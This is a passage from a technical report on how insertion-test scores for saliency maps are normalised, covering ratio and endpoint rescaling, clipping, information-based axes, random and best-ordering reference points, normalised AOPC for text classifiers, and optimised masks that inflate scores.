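Normalisation swaps both pairs. The factors here are between 2.4 and 2.9, compared with about 1.2 for MobileNetV2 in the original paper, so this version of the network must have been far less confident. A factor of 2.6 corresponds to a typical t of roughly 0.4, even though the test used only images that the network labelled correctly. At that level of confidence, t can vary a lot between images, and so can the weights 1/t. ResNet50V2 has factors of about 2.4 in the same table but no swaps, because the gaps between its methods are wider. The two swaps on MobileNetV2 leave differences of only 0.002, so both pairs are better treated as ties.

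Ratio normalisation leaves the start output in the score. The curve begins at b/t, so a map scores about b/t even if the output stays at b until the last pixel is inserted. The curve can also rise above 1 if a partly masked image gives a higher output than the original.

The method also requires t to be positive. This is no problem for probabilities, but logits can be negative. If t = −2 and two maps have raw scores of −3 and −4, dividing by t gives 1.5 and 2.0, which reverses their ranking.

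### Subtracting the start output as well

Endpoint normalisation deals with b by measuring each point as a share of the distance from b to t:

p′_k = (p_k − b)/(t − b)

S′ = (S − b)/(t − b)

Under endpoint normalisation, a curve that rises in a straight line scores 0.5, whatever b and t are. Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.90, a black start image 0.05 and a blurred start image 0.45, and the output rises linearly from each start. The raw scores are 0.475 and 0.675. Ratio normalisation turns them into 0.53 and 0.75, so the blurred start still looks much better. Endpoint normalisation gives 0.50 for both. But it removes only the difference in starting height, and in a real test a different start image also changes every image between the two ends.

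The regression score of Hama and colleagues subtracts the area under a straight line between b and t from the insertion score, so it equals (t − b) × (S′ − 0.5), where S′ is the endpoint-normalised score. A map that beats the straight line on one score therefore also beats it on the other, provided that t is greater than b. However, the regression score gives more weight to images with a wide gap between b and t, while S′ puts all images on the same scale and so magnifies small differences where the gap is narrow.

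This magnification can be considerable, as the following scores for two methods show:

| Image | b | t | Method A | Method B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Method A has the higher raw mean and still leads after ratio normalisation, by 0.86 to 0.82. Endpoint normalisation of each image puts B ahead, by 0.71 to 0.68. It gives image 2 16 times the weight of image 1, because the gap is 0.05 for image 2 and 0.80 for image 1. Ratio normalisation gave image 2 only three times the weight. B's lead of 0.01 on image 2, which the model barely responds to, therefore outweighs A's lead of 0.10 on image 1, which the model recognises.

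A tester can avoid this by taking the averages first and computing (mean S − mean b)/(mean t − mean b). In the example, A then scores 0.74 and B 0.64, the same order as the raw means. A single image with a tiny gap also has little effect on the scores. As with ratio normalisation, papers should state which of the two calculations they used.

### Using a curve's own minimum and maximum

The normalised area, or nAUC, in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, looks like the version with averages, but its constants are the lowest point m and highest point M of the mean curve itself:

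nAUC = (S − m)/(M − m)

Here S is the area under the mean curve. If that curve starts at its minimum and ends at its maximum, m and M are the model's mean outputs on the masked and original images, and the result is endpoint normalisation with averages. If the curve rises above its final value, M is its peak, which depends on the attribution method.

The scores needed some correction because the paper's classifiers are calibrated differently. HiT, for example, was trained with label smoothing of 0.1, which sets the target for the correct class at about 0.9 instead of 1. This makes the classifier less confident, which lowers its raw insertion scores for reasons unrelated to its saliency maps. Rescaling by each classifier's mean t and mean b would have made the same correction without letting the constants depend on the method.

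*Why do These Match?* had a more basic reason to rescale, because its models measure cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, so the raw area under a curve has no natural zero. The paper does not make clear whether each curve had its own constants, which could affect its ranking of the methods. On photographs of animals, RISE scored 77.8 out of 100 on insertion, and LIME and a sliding patch both scored 76.9, so a slightly higher peak in one set of curves could change their order.

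The sliding patch also scored 76.9 on deletion. If the deletion test blanked pixels to match the blank image that the insertion test started from, then restoring pixels in the reverse of the map's order would have scored 76.9 on insertion too. A value near 77 can therefore come from a map that is no better than its own reverse. Fixing the ends of a scale at 0 and 1 doesn't show what an uninformative map would score.

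### Testing the normalisations on Atari agents

Papers usually adopt a normalisation without comparing it with others. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) is an exception. It studied neural networks that play video games. For each action available in a game state, such a network outputs a Q-value, which is an estimate of the total future reward. A high Q-value can mean that the action is good or just that the game is going well, so Huber and colleagues measured both the Q-value of the chosen action and its advantage, which is roughly how much better that action is than the state's value overall.

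Q-values differ widely between states. For the agent that played Pac-Man, some were around 1 and others around 50. A map that recovers half of the output in both kinds of state scores 0.5 where the Q-value is 1 and 25 where it is 50, so an average of raw scores depends almost entirely on the states with high Q-values.

To choose a normalisation, they made saliency maps with 28 variants of occlusion. They ran the insertion test for each variant on 1,000 Pac-Man states, restoring about 1.2% of the pixels at a time. They then calculated the standard deviation of each variant's scores across the 1,000 states. The table gives the lowest and highest of the 28 standard deviations under each normalisation:

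| Normalisation | Q-value, lowest | Q-value, highest | Advantage, lowest | Advantage, highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.16 | 10.17 | 0.84 | 1.42 |
| Ratio | 1.14 | 2.06 | 1.99 | 3.78 |
| Endpoint | 10.33 | 48.56 | 9.45 | 165.20 |

Huber and colleagues picked the option with the lowest standard deviation, following a suggestion by Tomsett and colleagues (2020) that a low deviation is an early sign of a reliable measure. They therefore used ratio normalisation for Q-values and raw scores for advantages.

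They explain the poor result for endpoint normalisation by states in which the agent valued the fully masked screen more highly than the original. In those states t − b is negative, and dividing by it turns the curve upside down. Suppose the start output is 4 and the original output is 2, and two maps produce these curves:

| Map | Curve | Raw score | Endpoint-normalised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
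| A | 4, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 3.75 | 0.13 |
| B | 4, 2, 1, 1, 2 | 1.75 | 1.13 |

Map A keeps the output above map B's at every step between the masked and original images, but B gets a much higher normalised score. It is also unclear what a good map would look like in this case, because restoring all the pixels lowers the output.

Inversion probably isn't the whole explanation, since changing the sign of t − b doesn't make a score large. A standard deviation of 165 suggests that t and b were almost equal in at least one state. A single state could be responsible, since one score of about 5,200 and 999 scores close to zero would produce that figure. A raw score that differs from b by 1 becomes 5,000 when the gap between t and b is 0.0002.

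The results are good evidence against applying endpoint normalisation state by state to outputs of this kind. They are weaker evidence for the two options that Huber and colleagues chose, because standard deviation depends on the units. Dividing every raw Q-value score by 10 would reduce the range to 0.52–1.02, well below the range for ratio normalisation, without changing any comparison between maps. Ratio normalisation divides many Q-values by large numbers, which would shrink the spread even if the scores became no more reliable. It often divides advantages by small numbers, which increases the spread. The sizes of the numbers alone could therefore explain why ratio normalisation did better for one output and raw scores did better for the other.

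Scores should also vary when a method explains some states well and others badly. A measure that gave every map 0.5 would have a standard deviation of zero but would be useless.

A better test would check whether a normalisation gives a consistent ranking of the methods, by splitting the 1,000 states into two halves, ranking the 28 variants on each half and calculating the correlation between the two rankings. Dividing all scores by 10 would not change this correlation. Huber and colleagues used a similar check elsewhere in the paper to choose ten states to stand in for the full 1,000. The rank correlation between the ranking of the 28 variants on those ten states and the ranking on the full set was 0.96 for advantages and 0.95 for Q-values. They did not report this check for the three normalisations.

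There is still a good argument for dividing Q-values by t, because otherwise states worth 50 outweigh states worth 1. But the normalised scores are hard to read as shares of the original output. In the game Breakout, one version of LIME had a mean score of 7.48 with a standard deviation of 9.6, and maps of random values had a mean of 2.13. The agent's Q-values for partly masked screens were often several times higher than for the complete screen. Other combinations of method and masking in the same game had negative means, as low as −3.19.

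### Floors, exclusions and clipping

Classifier probabilities cause fewer problems than Q-values, but t can still be close to b or below it. For example, a blurred photograph of a sunset may be as recognisable as the original. Two papers from 2026 apply endpoint normalisation to each input separately and add safeguards against extreme scores.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, propose a form of integrated gradients that follows a path towards an even spread of probability over all classes, instead of starting from a chosen image. They compared it with ten other methods on six ImageNet classifiers. Their insertion test starts from a blurred image and uses

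p′_k = clip((p_k − b)/max(t − b, ε), 0, 1)

where ε is a small positive number and "clip" replaces values below 0 by 0 and values above 1 by 1.

The floor ε keeps the divisor positive, which prevents both division by zero and inversion. But it changes what the score measures on the affected images. Suppose b = 0.40 and t = 0.30, and a curve runs 0.40, 0.50, 0.45, 0.42, 0.30. Dividing by a tiny ε makes the three middle points very large and the last point very negative, and clipping turns the curve into 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, which has an area of 0.75. The score now measures how much of the test the output was above b, regardless of how far above. It is still between 0 and 1, but it is averaged with scores that measure something different.

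Clipping affects ordinary images too. Dividing by shared constants cannot change the order of two methods on one image, but clipping treats different parts of the curve differently, so it can. With b = 0.10 and t = 0.90, consider these two curves:

| Map | Curve | Raw score | Endpoint-normalised | Endpoint-normalised and clipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.10, 0.60, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
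| B | 0.10, 0.50, 0.98, 0.98, 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Map B leads only because of two points above t, and it loses the lead when clipping lowers their rescaled values to 1. Clipping suits a test of how quickly the original output returns, since any rise above t is irrelevant to that. It is less suitable for testing which pixels support the class, because it removes the advantage B gains from inserting distracting pixels last. Papers should at least report how often clipping applied, because it can change the result of a close comparison.

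Another option is to leave out images where the gap is too small. Martino and Tschiatschek do this for a second score, which also accounts for the size of the attribution values. They keep an image only if t exceeds b by more than 0.000001. This rule depends on the model, the image and the start image, but not on the saliency map, so it excludes the same images for every method on a given classifier, and comparisons between methods remain fair. Dropping an image whenever a method's normalised score looked extreme could instead leave each method with a different sample.

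Excluding images changes what the average represents. The model recognises the excluded images at least as well when they are blurred, so the remaining sample leans towards images in which fine detail matters. Starting from a black image instead of a blurred one, or using another classifier, would exclude different images. Two averages computed under the same rule may therefore cover different images. To compare classifiers, a tester could keep only the images that are eligible on all of them.

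The threshold of 0.000001 is also very low. It removes images with t below b, but keeps an image with a gap of 0.0001, whose curve endpoint normalisation magnifies 10,000 times. Clipping then turns that curve into almost nothing but zeros and ones. A threshold such as 0.05 would keep only images whose scores reflect the shape of the curve, but the sample would be smaller and more selective. No value is obviously correct, so it would be sensible to publish the number of excluded images and check whether the order of methods stays the same under a different threshold.

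Even with these safeguards, large differences between classifiers remain. In Martino and Tschiatschek's results, integrated gradients have an endpoint-normalised insertion score of 0.647 on Inception-v3 and 0.415 on ResNet-18. The models' outputs on the original and masked images cannot explain this difference. The maps for Inception-v3 may be better, or the network may handle partly blurred images better.

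*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the insertion test to models that give text answers to questions about images. The output is the likelihood the model assigns to its original answer, including its written reasoning, averaged over the tokens so that long answers are not penalised. One version of the test masks only the image and leaves the question and the earlier words of the answer visible. The start output can then be well above zero, because much of the answer is predictable from the text alone, so subtracting b makes good sense.

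Yuan and colleagues add a running maximum, which replaces every point of the normalised curve by the highest value reached so far:

r_k = max over j ≤ k of (p_j − b)/(t − b)

They then clip the result to between 0 and 1. The running maximum prevents the curve from falling, on the reasoning that more evidence should not make the answer less likely. It also raises the score of a curve with a brief spike. Suppose b = 0.10 and t = 0.90, and the curve is 0.10, 0.90, 0.20, 0.30, 0.90. Its endpoint-normalised score is 0.47. With the running maximum, the normalised curve becomes 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and scores 0.88, which is higher than the 0.77 of map A above, whose output rose steadily. The formula sets no minimum for t − b either, but t should rarely be lower than b because the model wrote the answer while looking at the complete input.

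### Measuring information instead of pixels

All of these normalisations change the vertical axis of the insertion curve. Kapishnikov and colleagues also changed the horizontal axis, which usually counts every pixel equally. On the usual axis, restoring 5% of the pixels counts the same whether they show clear sky or a leopard's face, although the face contains far more detail. Kapishnikov and colleagues instead estimate how much information the partly restored image contains from the size of its compressed file, in which edges and texture take up more space than smooth areas.

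Yang and colleagues describe their version of the procedure in detail:

1. Blur the whole image, with a blur radius of 20 pixels.
2. Restore the most important pixels at 25 levels between 0% and 100%, which gives 25 partly sharp images.
3. Compress each of them and divide its file size by that of the compressed original. The result is its information level.
4. Sort the partly sharp images from all photographs into 100 bins by information level.
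5. In each bin, take the median of p/t. These medians form the softmax information curve, and the area under it is the score.

A second version, the accuracy information curve, uses the share of images in each bin that the model classifies correctly.

The median prevents images with a very small t from dominating the result, as they can in a mean of ratios. If four images have ratios of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 5, the mean is 1.48 but the median is 0.3.

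Yang and colleagues suggest another measure for the horizontal axis, the multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM) between the partly sharp image and the original. MS-SSIM compares the structure of two images at several resolutions and is designed to ignore differences that people would not notice. Yang and colleagues prefer it because it spreads the images more evenly over the bins. With file sizes, few images fall into the lowest bins, and that part of the curve is noisy.

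They recomputed the scores with the same settings and only this measure changed, so the effect of the axis is easy to isolate. These are their results for DenseNet201, with the ratio-normalised insertion scores for comparison:

| Method | Insertion, by pixel share | Softmax curve, by file size | Softmax curve, by MS-SSIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 0.354 | 0.068 | 0.212 |
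| Guided integrated gradients | 0.370 | 0.058 | 0.221 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.307 | 0.109 | 0.194 |
| Plain gradient | 0.222 | 0.019 | 0.170 |
| Integrated gradients with IDGI | 0.492 | 0.241 | 0.286 |

The two softmax curves rank the first three methods in opposite orders. With file size on the horizontal axis, the blur version comes first and the guided version last, and MS-SSIM reverses the order. The blur version beats the guided one with file size and loses to it with MS-SSIM on all 11 classifiers, not just DenseNet201. None of the vertical rescalings that Yang and colleagues reported had an effect this large. Integrated gradients with IDGI stays first in all three columns, so a large enough lead can survive the change.

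A likely cause is how scattered the important pixels are. Isolated sharp dots on a blurred background add many small edges, which compress badly. A map made of such dots therefore reaches a high information level before it has restored much of the object, so measuring information by file size favours maps with compact regions. Kapishnikov and colleagues introduced the measure together with XRAI, an attribution method that ranks whole regions of the image, and supported it partly by showing that the measure's rankings agreed with the visual quality of the maps. This agreement is reassuring if the maps are meant for people to look at, but a classifier may be using scattered details. MS-SSIM has a similar weakness, because it discounts differences that people overlook but that may affect the model's output.

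Whether a method counts as an improvement can depend on the choice of axis. When Singhi and Kumari added IDGI to integrated gradients on ResNet152V2, the raw insertion score rose from 0.197 to 0.270. The score for the softmax curve plotted against file size fell from 0.260 to 0.240, and the score for the curve plotted against MS-SSIM stayed at 0.221.

Information curves also no longer compare methods photograph by photograph. Two methods that restore the same share of a photograph's pixels can produce images with different information levels, which go into different bins. A bin may then contain mostly photographs of birds for one method and mostly photographs of cars for the other, and no photograph has its own score for a sign test. A tester who wants an information-based axis could draw a separate curve for each photograph, plotting p/t against the information levels of its 25 versions,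 and then average the areas under the curves. This would keep the comparison on the same photographs, although the tester would still have to choose between file size and MS-SSIM.

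## Random and best possible orderings as reference points

Endpoint normalisation makes every insertion curve run from 0 to 1, but the area that an ordering can reach between those two points still depends on how the classifier combines its evidence. Take the photograph of the dog again, cut into four patches, and two classifiers that both give "dog" 0.10 on the start image and 0.90 on the whole photograph. The first recognises the dog only when it sees the head and the body together. The second needs just one of them, and either will do. These are the raw scores over all 24 possible orders of the patches:

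| Ordering | Needs head and body | Needs head or body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Random, on average | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Best | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The best possible saliency map for the first classifier scores 0.60, which is lower than a random ordering scores on the second. Rescaling by t and b can't correct this, because both classifiers have the same t and b. A score can also exceed t, or fall below b if the first restored pixels suggest another class.

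A floor and a ceiling specific to the model and image are more informative. The floor is the score of a random ordering, which takes one extra insertion test to measure, or a few if the tester averages over several random orderings. The ceiling is the score of the best possible ordering, which is much harder to find.

### Random ordering as a floor

Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, used a random floor to find out whether robust classifiers have better saliency maps than ordinary ones. They compared three versions of the ResNet18 network on CIFAR10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes:

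- a standard version, with an accuracy of 84%
- a version trained on images with added random noise, with an accuracy of 70%
- a Bayesian version, in which each weight is a probability distribution instead of a single number, with an accuracy of 68%

Their insertion test starts from an image of average colour, restores 5% of the pixels at a time and stops at 45%. The curve tracks the accuracy over 5,000 images instead of the probability of a class. More accurate models would have higher curves, so Nielsen and colleagues scaled the results until the random line was always equal to one. In effect, they divided each point a_k of a method's curve by the point r_k of the random curve at the same share of restored pixels:

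q_k = a_k / r_k

A value of 1.2 then means 20% more correct classifications than with randomly chosen pixels. Of the six attribution methods compared, only Grad-CAM was significantly better than random on insertion, and only Grad-CAM was worse than random on deletion. A table of unscaled scores would not have shown that the other five methods failed to beat chance on insertion.

The divisor here changes along the curve, so this scaling can reorder methods even on a single model, which dividing by one shared constant cannot do. Suppose a random ordering and two methods produce these curves:

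| Ordering | Curve | Area | Area ÷ random area | Area after dividing each point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 0.10, 0.40, 0.60, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.59 | 1.18 | 1.32 |
| B | 0.10, 0.30, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.23 | 1.29 |

Method B has the larger area under its insertion curve, but A scores higher when each point is divided by the random curve's value at that point. A's advantage comes early, where the random curve is low, so a small gain in accuracy becomes a large relative gain. Dividing each method's total area by the area under the random curve avoids this effect.

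A high floor also leaves less room for improvement. A network trained on noisy images can probably classify scattered pixels on a flat background more accurately than a standard network. If random ordering gave it 60% accuracy and the best possible ordering gave 70%, dividing by the floor would limit every method to a score of 1.17. On a standard network with 20% at random and 84% at best, a method could score up to 4.2. Dividing by the floor alone could therefore make robust models look less explainable just because they are robust.

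Nielsen and colleagues concluded that neither insertion nor deletion is a reliable test, because the two conflict. They proposed a replacement, EvalAttAI, which adds a tenth of the saliency map to the image several times, without masking anything, and measures how quickly the accuracy falls. Only plain gradients and SmoothGrad consistently beat random noise on this test. No type of model did best with every method, although the Bayesian one did with plain gradients. The success of plain gradients is not very surprising, because the gradient is the direction in which a small change to the image alters the output fastest, so the test comes close to rewarding a map for being a gradient.

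### Dividing by the floor or subtracting it

The insertion scores of Fel and colleagues for four ImageNet classifiers include a random ordering, so anyone can recalculate them relative to the floor. These are the results for plain gradients:

| Classifier | Random | Plain gradient | Gradient ÷ random | Gradient − random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.233 | 0.363 | 1.558 | 0.130 |
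| VGG16 | 0.166 | 0.303 | 1.825 | 0.137 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.138 | 0.253 | 1.833 | 0.115 |
| EfficientNet | 0.115 | 0.229 | 1.991 | 0.114 |

By raw score, ResNet50V2 ranks first and EfficientNet last. Dividing by the random score reverses the order of all four classifiers. Subtracting the random score instead puts VGG16 first, followed by ResNet50V2, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet. The published scores are rounded too coarsely to separate VGG16 from MobileNetV2 by ratio, or MobileNetV2 from EfficientNet by difference. But the rounding is far too small to explain ResNet50V2's drop from first to last after division.

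RISE has the same raw order as plain gradients, and dividing by the floor reverses it too, this time with clear gaps. The ratios are 2.34 for ResNet50V2, 2.92 for VGG16, 3.21 for MobileNetV2 and 3.82 for EfficientNet. Subtracting the floor instead puts all four classifiers between 0.305 and 0.324, with EfficientNet first. For plain gradients, EfficientNet ranks first after division but last after subtraction.

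Choosing between the two calculations requires knowing how far the best possible ordering scores above a random one on each classifier. If the best ordering scored 0.80 on both ResNet50V2 and EfficientNet, plain gradients would have achieved 23% of the possible improvement on ResNet50V2 and 17% on EfficientNet. If the best ordering scored only 0.50 on EfficientNet, plain gradients would have achieved 30% there, more than on ResNet50V2.

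Using the same random score as the floor for every method doesn't change their order within a single classifier, but it can expose results that need checking. In the table by Fel and colleagues, two methods, occlusion and the gradient multiplied by the pixel value, score below random on three of the four classifiers. Occlusion on ResNet50V2 scores 0.154 on insertion and 0.350 on deletion, both worse than random ordering. An uninformative map would score near random on both tests. If the two tests used the same gray masking, reversing the occlusion map's order would give 0.350 on insertion and 0.154 on deletion, close to the results for plain gradients. A reversed sign in the calculation would explain this pattern, although the paper doesn't report one.

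The choice of random ordering also affects the floor. In both papers, the random ordering restores single pixels scattered evenly over the image, whereas Grad-CAM restores compact regions. Some of Grad-CAM's lead over random may come from compactness alone, because a classifier can recognise more in a whole patch than in the same number of scattered pixels. A smooth random map or the Grad-CAM map of a different photograph would be a stricter floor for such methods.

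### The best and worst orderings of words

*Normalized AOPC* uses both ends of the achievable range, for classifiers of text. AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The tester masks the words of a text one at a time and averages the loss of output over all N steps:

AOPC = (1/N) × Σ_i (t − output with the first i words masked)

Masking the most important words first gives a score called comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Masking the least important words first gives sufficiency, where lower is better. Sufficiency is closely related to the insertion score, because both measure the output while only the most important words are visible. With one word per curve step, sufficiency equals t − S + (t − b)/(2N). The last term appears only because the two scores treat the ends of the curve differently.

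Four toy models show how the achievable range depends on the model. Each has four inputs, which are either 0 (masked) or 1 (visible):

f1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4

f2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4

f3 = 0.7(x_1 or x_2) + 0.3(x_3 or x_4)

f4 = 0.7(x_1 and x_2) + 0.3(x_3 and x_4)

All four output 1 when every input is visible and 0 when every input is masked. Ratio and endpoint normalisation would therefore leave their scores unchanged, but the limits are very different:

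| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| f1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| f2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| f3 | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| f4 | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The correct attributions for f1 and f2 are known because both models are simple weighted sums. Masking the inputs of f1 from the largest weight to the smallest lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, for an average of 0.75. The average for f2 is 0.90. Both attributions are perfect, and f2 scores higher only because it depends mainly on one input. The way the inputs interact affects the scores of f3 and f4 even more, and the worst ordering for f4 scores higher (0.65) than the best ordering for f3 (0.60).

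The proposed normalisation places each score between the two limits for the same model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC)/(highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

The formula printed in the paper subtracts the highest value in the numerator, which would put every score between −1 and 0. The paper's pseudocode subtracts the lowest value instead, and this report does the same. After normalisation, the perfect attributions for f1 and f2 both have a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0.

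Zero on this scale is the worst ordering, so chance has no fixed place on it. For the two dog classifiers, the same formula applied to insertion scores puts random ordering at 0.33 for the one that needs both head and body, and at 0.67 for the one that needs either. Suppose a map for the first classifier restores grass between the head and the body, and a map for the second restores grass before the head. Their raw scores are 0.40 and 0.60, and both get a normalised score of 0.50. The first map is better than chance, but the second is worse. If R is the score of a random ordering and U that of the best one, a scale that starts at chance would be

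S′ = (S − R)/(U − R)

The first map then scores 0.25 and the second −0.50. This version requires scores for the random and best possible orderings, but not for the worst.

### Searching for the limits

*Normalized AOPC* finds the exact limits for short texts by trying all N! orderings, which is about 479 million for 12 words. An exact search can run the model only 2^12 = 4,096 times, once for each way to choose which of the 12 words to mask, because different orderings share most of their masked texts. A program can then build up the best ordering from smaller sets of masked words to larger ones, since the best way to reach any set is the best way to reach one of the sets with one word fewer, plus one more step.

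For longer texts, the paper uses beam search, with a beam of B orderings:

1. Start with an empty ordering.
2. Extend every ordering in the beam by each of its remaining words, and run the model on each result.
3. Keep the B extensions with the highest total loss of output so far.
4. Repeat until every ordering contains all the words, and take the best one.
5. Run the search again, this time keeping the lowest totals, to find the other limit.

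This takes about B·N² model evaluations. The search may discard an ordering that starts badly and ends well, so it can underestimate the upper limit and overestimate the lower one. A normalised score can then fall slightly outside the range from 0 to 1. The paper therefore recommends doubling B until the limits stop changing.

A beam width of 5 was enough for four of the five datasets. At that width, a 100-word text took about a minute on a fast graphics processor, and a 512-token text took about ten minutes. The fifth dataset, AG-News, needed a beam width of 1,000, although its texts are shorter than those in two of the other datasets. This may be because several words had to be removed together before the output changed, and a narrow beam can easily miss such combinations.

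The experiments cover twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five datasets. The models classify reviews as positive or negative in Yelp, IMDB and SST-2, sort news items by topic in AG-News, and decide whether one sentence follows from another in SNLI. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first and poor for the second.

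The next table compares the rankings before and after normalisation on the longer texts. It uses Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
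| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The correlations for models range from 0.25 to 1.00, and those for methods within a model from 0.81 to 0.99. Small changes in ranking can produce low values for models, because the experiments include only three models trained on AG-News and three on SNLI. With three models, a single swap lowers the correlation for a method from 1 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.81 between rankings of methods means that about one pair in ten changed places. The limits differ from text to text, so normalising each text before averaging gives some texts more weight than others. The same happens with any constant that varies by image.

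The paper recommends normalising whenever a comparison involves more than one model, even if the models differ only in the random seed used in training, and when judging whether a single score is high or low. According to the paper, normalising is unnecessary for ranking attribution methods on one model and one dataset, though the experiments covered too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. Eleven published studies had compared unnormalised scores across models, so some of their conclusions may change.

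Scores still differed between models after normalisation. On Yelp, the best attribution method reached a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Because normalisation accounts for the range of scores each model can achieve, this gap is better evidence than a raw difference that the maps for the RoBERTa model are worse.

### From words to pixels

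A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels to order. A beam search with B = 5 would need about 12.6 billion model evaluations for this one photograph, and an exact search is infeasible.

The search becomes practical if the test restores patches instead of pixels. A 7 by 7 grid has 49 patches, so a beam of 5 needs about 12,000 evaluations, roughly 1.5 times as many as RISE uses for one map. A 4 by 4 grid has 65,536 possible combinations of visible patches, few enough to find the exact ceiling for a modest number of photographs. The attribution methods would have to be scored on the same patches, for example by averaging each map within each patch. The ceiling for patches doesn't apply to a test on pixels, because there are many more possible orderings of pixels and some may score higher.

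Another approach is to optimise the insertion score directly. The ceiling is at least as high as the score of any ordering, so a strong optimiser gives a lower bound on it. Møller and colleagues define the best ordering as the permutation of the pixels with the largest area under the curve. If the best set of n pixels is always part of the best set of n + 1, one ordering is best at every point of the curve. They concede that this condition is unrealistic for many models. For instance, the head may be the best single patch to show, while the body and legs together score higher than any pair that includes the head. The best ordering is then a compromise between different points of the curve.

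However, their network Ra-NEM is a poor upper reference point, because RISE beat it on VGG16 without optimising the score. Ra-NEM learns from 10,000 photographs and then produces a map for a new one without further optimisation, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area. Its score could also still be improved. On ResNet50, evaluating eight points of the curve for each training image instead of six raised its score for insertion minus deletion from 0.607 to 0.617.

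In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) also train a network to produce maps that do well on both tests. Sorting is a problem for such training because a small change in the map usually leaves the pixel order unchanged, which gives the network nothing to learn from. They replace the sort with a soft version that gives each region a partial place at several ranks. Their network can also adjust its map to a new photograph in a few extra optimisation steps.

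On the classifier ViT-B/16, the network has an insertion score of 0.611, or 0.649 after three extra steps, while the best other method scores 0.638. On ConvNeXt Small, Grad-CAM scores 0.627, which is higher than the network both before (0.591) and after (0.608) the extra steps. The network optimises insertion and deletion with equal weight, which may lower its insertion score. Its deletion score on ConvNeXt Small is much better than Grad-CAM's (0.174 against 0.275), but a good compromise between the two tests isn't enough to make it a ceiling on insertion.

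To limit what their network can exploit, Schinagl and colleagues rank the regions of a grid during training, with 7 to 28 regions per side, and vary the grid's size and position. They argue that optimising single pixels would teach the network to use fine artefacts that exploit weaknesses of the particular classifier. An optimiser without this restriction gets much higher scores.

### When an ordering scores too well

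Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, optimise a set of masks separately for each image. Their procedure, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), looks for five masks that leave 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image visible. Each mask gives every pixel a value between 0 (fully masked) and 1 (fully visible), and 100 optimisation steps adjust these values to raise the logit of the class. A penalty keeps the visible area close to its target, and each mask must contain the previous one. The average of the five masks is the saliency map, which is then scored with the ordinary insertion test.

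On 3,000 ImageNet photographs, EQO scored 0.729 on VGG16 and 0.849 on ResNet50. The best ordinary attribution method scored 0.487 and 0.566 respectively. If EQO's scores are estimates of the ceiling, the best ordinary maps achieve about two thirds of the possible area. The true ceiling is probably higher, because EQO optimises a logit using soft masks, while the insertion test measures a probability under a strict ordering.

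The objection is that these orderings may raise the classifier's output through a process it doesn't use for the original photograph. The maps consist of scattered fragments, and Zhang and McMillan tested in several ways whether the fragments still work as evidence of the object.

To see which parts of the network the score depends on, they first switched off channels in the last block of feature maps for each original photograph. They always chose the channel whose removal lowered the class probability most, and stopped when the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with the same channels switched off. Ordinary methods kept 36% to 42% of their score on VGG16 and 38% to 46% on ResNet50. EQO kept 79% on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, so most of its score came through other channels. Switching off the same number of random channels on VGG16 barely changed any method's score.

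The second test replaced the photograph with a black image and used EQO to try to produce each of the other 999 ImageNet classes in turn. It succeeded for 97% of the classes on ResNet50 and 95% on VGG16. A black image contains no evidence of any object, so the masks must have created patterns of their own through the arrangement of black areas against the average colour used for masking.

These results are convincing for convolutional networks, although the channel test depends on the layer, the order in which channels are removed and the choice to set them to zero, which may put the network into an unnatural state. EQO still differed clearly from the other methods across three layers and three stopping points on VGG16. On the vision transformer DeiT-Small, where the test masks image patches instead of channels, EQO kept 45% of its score, about the same as two ordinary methods with 46% and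 47%. Two other measures showed the problem more clearly on this model. The black-image test had a success rate of 99.5%, and EQO moved the network's internal activity further from its values on the original photograph than any other method did.

EQO's score is still valid as an estimate of the largest possible area, since the insertion test allows any ordering and these orderings reach 0.729 and 0.849. But they set an unsuitable standard for saliency maps. Even a map that perfectly described how the classifier recognised the original photograph could not be expected to score that high, so it would seem to fall short.

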